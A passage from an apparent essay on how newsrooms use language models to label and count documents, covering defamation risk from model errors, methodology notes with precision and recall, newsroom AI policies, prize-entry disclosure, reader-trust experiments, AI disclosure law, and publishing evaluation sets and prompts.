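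Other kinds of evidence can be more decisive. Hal Finney received the first Bitcoin payment from Satoshi and had the right technical background, but he was running in a race while Satoshi was sending emails. The strongest proof would be a new message signed with one of Satoshi's private keys, the secret codes that control the coins. 虎嗅网 warns that even a signature may not remain reliable proof, because someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the keys to many of Satoshi's early coins and sign with them.

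The published evidence makes Back a serious candidate but falls well short of identifying him as Satoshi, and a mistake could be dangerous. Satoshi may own about 1.1 million bitcoins, worth some $139 billion at the 2025 peak, so anyone the public believes to be Satoshi becomes a target for extortion and kidnapping, whether or not they have the money.

### Defamation law

Defamation law protects people's reputations. Calling a doctor an abuser obviously damages the doctor's reputation, but calling somebody the inventor of Bitcoin may not damage theirs. In the United States, what the doctor would have to prove in a defamation suit depends partly on whether the doctor is a public figure.

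Public officials and public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", a standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that the publisher acted out of spite. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court explained that a publisher is reckless only if it had serious doubts about the truth. Failing to investigate isn't enough by itself, but a court may infer recklessness if the publisher had obvious reasons to doubt the source.

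Knowing that a model sometimes errs is probably not the same as knowing that a specific claim is likely false. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as having been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in 2025. The court held, among other things, that knowing a mistake was possible fell far short of being aware that this statement was probably false. The ruling came from a trial court and concerned the company that made the model, not a newsroom that relied on it.

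A newsroom may know a lot about its own model's errors. If its evaluation set shows that two-thirds of the flags are wrong, an editor who publishes a flagged name without reading the order already has figures showing that the accusation is probably false. A newsroom shouldn't avoid testing for this reason, because private individuals who sue usually need to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, and using an untested model to accuse someone looks careless in itself.

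Reading the original also has a legal benefit. Most American states protect a fair and accurate report of an official record, even if the record turns out to be wrong. This protection may cover a story that correctly reports an allegation in a medical board's order, but it does not cover a story based on a model's summary that turned the allegation into a finding.

Canadian law puts more of the burden on the publisher. Courts presume that a defamatory statement is false, so the newspaper has to prove it true or establish another defence. The most relevant defence comes from *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that a publisher can avoid liability for a false statement on a matter of public interest if it was diligent in trying to verify the statement. Courts consider the seriousness of the allegation, the reliability of the source, the urgency of the story,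 and whether the newspaper sought and accurately reported the other side. A model's flag would be a weak source by that standard, however accurate the model is on average. The steps taken to check Marsh's order are the kind of diligence the defence requires.

### Corrections and disputes

Outsiders can find errors more easily in text a model has written than in labels it has assigned. In 2023 the technology site CNET corrected 41 of 77 articles drafted by an AI tool, after readers and other journalists noticed mistakes. Hardly any outsiders can find errors in a count if the newsroom doesn't publish the labels behind it, so a lack of corrections is weak evidence that the count is right. A person named in a story has a reason to complain and knows some of the facts, but may be unable to prove that a claim is false, as Back's case shows.

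When a complaint turns out to be justified, the newsroom should correct the entry and search the other published cases for the same mistake, including those of people who haven't complained. A model that mistook an allegation for a finding in one order has probably done so in others with the same layout. The search is much easier if the newsroom has kept the original documents, the model's answers, and a record of who checked each one.

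## What newsrooms tell readers about the method

Readers who want to judge a claim such as "6 percent of a billionaire's posts are about race" depend on the methodology note, the newsroom's account of how it gathered, labelled and checked its data. No single document can show that the figure is right, whereas a newsroom that accuses a doctor based on a disciplinary order can link to the order.

### The five-item proposal

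In August 2026 IRE published a proposal by the journalist who analysed Elon Musk's posts for The Washington Post, setting out what a newsroom's note on its method should contain. Under the proposal, a note should describe the dataset, name the model, define the category and give the size of the evaluation set. It should also report how often the model matched the human labels and, if reporters later corrected some labels by hand, how accurate the numbers in the story are.

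The Washington Post's note covers nearly all of this in 106 words. The journalist writes such notes with a friend in mind, a professor in a quantitative field who mostly works with tidy data and wonders how anyone can extract meaning from 73,000 tweets. Someone like that is a good reader to write for because they will notice a missing number that most subscribers would overlook.

The proposal contrasts this approach with a Washington Times article that cited chatbots as authorities on an election. The article opened by reporting that ChatGPT could find no third-place candidate in American history who had moved into second place days after the vote. It also quoted odds of "less than 1 in trillions" from SuperGrok, a paid version of Musk's chatbot. A failed search is evidence only if readers know which elections it covered. Odds that small make sense only if late-counted ballots are random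 draws from the same voters as the early ones. They often aren't, because postal ballots and particular districts can favour one candidate.

A methodology note could not have made the SuperGrok figure reliable, because nobody could check a sample of such answers against the truth. IRE's rule is that a newsroom shouldn't trust a model's answer if neither the reporter nor an expert source can tell whether it is right.

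### What the list leaves out

The list does not include precision or recall, and the Musk analysis showed that without them an accuracy rate is little help in judging a count. A newsroom can supply both by publishing numbers of posts instead of a percentage. A hypothetical note might read, "In a random sample of 400 posts, our reporters found 40 attacks on judges. The model caught 34 of them and wrongly flagged nine other posts." Readers who have never heard of recall can follow this note, and the professor can calculate from it that recall was 85 percent, precision 79 percent and accuracy 96 percent.

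The accuracy of corrected labels can also mislead readers. Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts and flags 600, of which 200 are false alarms, and it misses another 500 that belong in the category. Its accuracy is 93 percent. Reporters then read all 600 flagged posts and remove the false alarms, which raises the accuracy to 95 percent. But the count falls from 600 to 400, further from the true figure of 900. The newsroom should therefore report the total as a minimum, "at least 400."

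A story that compares parties or periods needs an error rate for each. The Post gave one accuracy rate for 40 months of posts, so its readers can't tell whether the model erred more often in the recent months. The list also leaves out how the newsroom chose its sample, whether the people labelling it had seen the model's answers, and whether other models and prompts gave the same result.

The journalist left the full prompt out of the Post's note because it was too long. Length is a fair reason to keep it out of a newspaper article, but the newsroom could still link to it. The published definition covers posts "about race or racism", and a reader might wonder whether that includes a complaint about diversity programmes that never mentions race. The full prompt may settle such cases. If it doesn't, readers who can see it will learn that the newsroom left those cases to the model.

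### Four published accounts

The table compares four accounts from 2025 and 2026. The last describes the software that The New York Times used to detect duplicate pages in the Epstein files. This software is not a language model, but it raises the same questions.

| | The Post: Musk's posts | ProPublica: science grants | Bhargava: quoted "ums" | The Times: duplicate pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 65,918 posts | More than 3,400 grants | 8,066 stories from 45 sites | 2.7 million pages |
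| Explanation of the task | One-sentence definition | Main part of the prompt | Description of each step | Formula and cut-off |
| Human check | 400 posts | Every detail in the story | A few stories, and all eight quotations with "um" | 400 pairs of pages |
| Error figures | 93% accuracy | Not needed for checked examples | Precision and recall above 95% | 28% precision, 86% recall |

ProPublica didn't need to publish an error rate because it reported individual grants that its staff had confirmed, not a percentage. Its prompt, which Willison reproduces, was more useful to readers than an error rate would have been, because they could use it to judge whether the question encouraged the model to make up reasons.

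The Times's figures are the least flattering and the most informative. They imply that the detector was about 82 percent accurate, but only the precision figure shows that most of the pages it set aside were not exact copies. Bhargava's figures look much better, but they come from so few stories that the true rates could be noticeably lower.

Where a newsroom explains its method affects whether readers see the explanation. The Post printed its note at the end of the story, so the note also appeared when The Philadelphia Inquirer republished the piece. ProPublica explained its prompt in a separate article, which a reader of the original story could easily miss.

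Some newsrooms disclose who built a tool but not how well it performs. News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* describes how the AP searched more than 100 podcasts for remarks by Kash Patel, Donald Trump's choice to run the FBI, using a tool built by Ernest Kung, an AI product manager. The AP credited Kung at the end of the story alongside the reporters' bylines, the first time it had credited someone in his role. Readers can learn from the credit that the AP used software, but not how many of Patel's remarks the search may have missed.

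### Rules for prose and rules for analysis

Newsrooms have said more about AI-written text than about AI-assisted counting. CNTI (2026) reviewed research covering 97 newsroom policies and found that the policies focused more on generative than on analytic AI. According to the review, such research lags behind the policies, so some newsrooms may have addressed analytic AI since.

The Associated Press shows how rules on AI-generated prose have developed. The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI* reported that in 2023 AP barred its journalists from using ChatGPT to create publishable content and told them to treat AI output as unvetted source material. AP's later *Updates to generative AI standards* allowed a model to suggest headlines for an editor to review. By July 2026 journalists could also use AI for early research, translation, transcription and document summaries,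 according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). A journalist must review all the output.

That last rule suits a headline or a summary, but it is hard to apply to a column of labels. A journalist who reviewed all 65,918 labels on Musk's posts would have had little need for the model. For a count, "review" has to mean testing a random sample, and a policy should define it that way. Otherwise a reporter could glance down the column and claim to have complied. Even ordinary review may be getting harder. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on 20 media managers, describes human oversight as increasingly under pressure.

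The Asahi Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers, adopted rules on November 1, 2026 that divide AI use into support, organising and generation. The newspaper will explain its use of AI to readers when generation plays a large part, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026). Labelling a politician's posts would probably count as organising. If so, the newspaper could publish a front-page finding based entirely on a model's labels without having to explain its use of AI.

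Other policies depend on how large a role AI played, whatever the task. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) lists spotting patterns in large data sets among the possible uses and makes special provision for stories in which AI plays a major role. FāVS News, a small American site, uses much of the same wording in its *AI Policy* and promises to tell readers how and why it used AI in such stories. The Guardian's code, amended in March 2026, requires openness with readers and a senior editor's approval for significant uses, according to Creative Brands' *The Guardian updates editorial code to define clear rules for generative AI*. Under the New York Times's 2024 principles, the paper should explain how it reduces risks such as bias and inaccuracy when it makes substantial use of generative AI. These rules cover analysis, but none of the wording described here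 specifies an error rate.

Editors actively enforce rules on using AI in prose. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*, reports that Nieman Lab contacted 24 American newspapers and none of the opinion editors who replied would accept an op-ed written by AI. The Financial Times added a note to an article by a Harvard professor who had used AI to condense his own work. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, doubts that a rule against this makes sense, since Microsoft Word has long flagged problems with sentence structure. A writer can at least check a condensed version of their own essay, but a badly chosen model can change a published count by half, and people outside the newsroom may not notice.

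The Society of Professional Journalists could address this in its voluntary ethics code, which many American newsrooms follow. It is revising the code for the first time since 2014, according to ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026).

### What the Pulitzer Prizes ask

Prize juries get a disclosure that readers may never see. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2026 Journalism Submission Guidelines, Requirements and FAQs* require entrants to describe any novel methods, including the use of AI, behind their research, reporting and storytelling. Each answer can run to 2,000 characters, about three times the length of the Post's note, but entrants aren't asked for an error rate. A separate question covers significant challenges to the entry's honesty, fairness and accuracy.

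The Pulitzer Prizes have a stricter rule for photographers. Since the 2026 competition, entrants in the two photography categories have had to attest that they used no AI tools in the entered work. Marjorie Miller, the prizes' administrator, told Nieman Lab that AI also might not be appropriate for writing and editing entered stories.

*Journalism Prize Groups Mull How Use of AI Should Influence Their Decisions* (Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 2024) reports that five of 45 finalists disclosed AI use in 2024, the first year disclosure was required. The Decoder reports that a record eight winners and finalists disclosed it in 2026, and that some used AI quite cautiously. The Minnesota Star Tribune had ChatGPT translate a shooter's diary written in imitation Cyrillic, then asked language experts to check the result. The New York Times reversed the usual order by classifying the Securities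 and Exchange Commission's cryptocurrency cases by hand and then using GPT-5 to check the labels. If GPT-5 wrongly questioned a label, the reporters had to recheck the case, which took a few minutes, and the mistake could enter the count only if they accepted it.

A prize jury can't tell whether a search was any good from the statement "we used a language model to search the files." Asking entrants how they tested the model and what the results were would add a line or two to the entry form. Because newsrooms care about prizes, asking might do more than a policy to make testing routine.

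### How disclosure affects readers' trust

Audiences in several studies clearly wanted journalists to disclose AI use, according to OpenNews' *Creating a Public AI Policy for Your Newsroom*. In a 2024 survey by Trusting News, an American organisation that helps newsrooms earn trust, about 94 percent of respondents wanted disclosure. The respondents chose to answer a survey offered by their local newsroom, so the figure may not hold for the general public.

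Yet disclosure tends to lower readers' trust. In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed nearly 1,500 Americans real AI-generated articles, but labeled them as AI-generated for only some readers. Those readers trusted the news less, although they did not rate the articles as less accurate or fair. The effect was concentrated among people who already trusted the news and knew more about journalism. It largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources used to generate it.

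In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, with some of the headlines labelled "AI-generated". Participants rated the labelled headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". It arose because participants assumed that AI had written the headlines entirely, without human supervision.

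Both experiments tested labels on generated text, so they offer only indirect evidence about methodology notes, but they suggest that a vague note is the worst kind. Readers could easily take "This story was produced with the help of AI" to mean that a chatbot wrote it. That misreading is much less likely with "A model sorted the posts by topic, and our reporters checked 400 of its decisions", which also resembles the list of sources that restored most of the lost trust in Toff and Simon's study. Researchers could test this directly by giving readers the same story with no note, a vague note or a full one, then asking how much they trust it and what they think the model did.

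Some journalists conclude from results like these that newsrooms should disclose only significant uses, since labeling every trivial one would reduce trust without any benefit. Others want to disclose everything, because a newsroom caught hiding a use looks worse than one that admits it. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, offers support for the second view. It reports 13 experiments, mostly on work outside journalism. People who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who stayed silent, but those exposed by somebody else were trusted least.

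For accountability reporting, a workable test for disclosing the use of a model is whether its mistakes could have changed what the newsroom published. By this test, a newsroom need not disclose a spelling checker, or a transcription model if the reporter confirmed every quotation against the recording. It should disclose a model that labelled the posts behind a percentage, even if this lowers readers' trust, because the aim should be trust that matches the evidence. A reader who becomes more doubtful on learning that the model missed a third of the relevant posts has understood the finding correctly.

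### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to disclose when AI has generated or altered a text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. Article 50 exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that edits everything it prints can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label.

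The duty doesn't normally apply to analysis. If a reporter writes a story about a senator's insults, the text is the reporter's, even if a model assigned every label used to count them. The duty could apply if a newsroom publishes text that a model wrote, such as a searchable database with a generated explanation for each of 3,400 grants. If editors had read only a sample of those explanations, they could not safely rely on the exemption. A line above the database stating that a model wrote the explanations should be enough to meet the duty.

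New York's proposed FAIR News Act, introduced in early 2026, is stricter about AI-written text than European rules are. As introduced, it would require both a disclaimer on news content that generative AI had substantially created and review by a human editor before publication, whereas in Europe review is a way to avoid the label. A story that a reporter wrote about a model's findings would probably not count as substantially created by AI. The bill would also require news organisations to tell their staff how they use AI. That disclosure could cover analysis, but it would not go to readers.

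Neither measure would have required anything in the Post's methodology note. A newsroom can still be sued for defamation over a badly wrong count, but no AI labeling rule requires it to show how it counted.

### Publishing the labels, prompts and code

Senator Ted Cruz's list of grants is a good argument for publishing the data behind a finding. Because Cruz released the whole database, ProPublica could find a study of mint plants in it and question why it was included. If he had released only the total, nobody could have shown that the list was full of mistakes. A politician whose posts a newsroom has counted deserves the same chance to check the data for mistakes.

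Suppose a newsroom uses a language model to flag posts in which a governor attacks the press, and reports 132 attacks in two years. The governor can only deny the total unless the newsroom also publishes the flagged posts. The governor's staff can then read them in an afternoon and object to 15, and the newsroom can correct those or explain why they count. But critics can't find missed attacks by reading only the flagged posts, so every correction will lower the total. The newsroom should publish the unflagged posts too, so that the governor's opponents can look for attacks the model missed.

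The smallest useful release is the evaluation set. A file of 400 posts, with the human label and the model's label beside each, lets anyone calculate precision, recall and the margin of error. A critic who thinks the reporters were biased can relabel the same posts and see how much the result changes. The prompt and the code let another person rerun the labelling or find a mistake in the arithmetic. Saved labels show which documents produced the published number, but not how the model reached its answers.

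Publishing everything is sometimes wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 disciplinary orders, 33 of the model's 49 flags were false. A newsroom that posted the raw labels with the doctors' names would accuse 33 people of sexual misconduct without evidence, which its reporters had read the orders to prevent. For private individuals, a newsroom should publish only confirmed cases and report the model's errors as totals.

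Prompts can also contain sensitive information. For their investigation in Utah, ProPublica and The Salt Lake Tribune gave a model confirmed cases of sexual misconduct as examples, and details in such cases could identify a patient. A newsroom can publish such a prompt with invented examples in place of the real ones, as long as it tells readers about the substitution. Anyone who reruns the altered prompt may get slightly different labels.

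Platforms and publishers also limit what a newsroom can release. X's developer terms restrict republishing posts in bulk but generally allow sharing their ID numbers. A newsroom can publish those numbers with its labels, and readers can look up each post. If the politician deletes a post, outsiders can no longer check that label, so the newsroom should keep its own copy. Bhargava's 8,066 news stories belong to their publishers, but a list of links would let others retrace most of the work.

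Leaked material is the hardest to open to checking, because even a short passage may reveal who recorded a meeting or copied a file. The newsroom can still publish its codebook, its prompt and the number of errors of each kind. It can also ask an outside specialist to sign a confidentiality agreement, relabel a random sample and publish the result. The people described in the story would not be able to check the labels themselves, but they could read the findings of someone independent who had.
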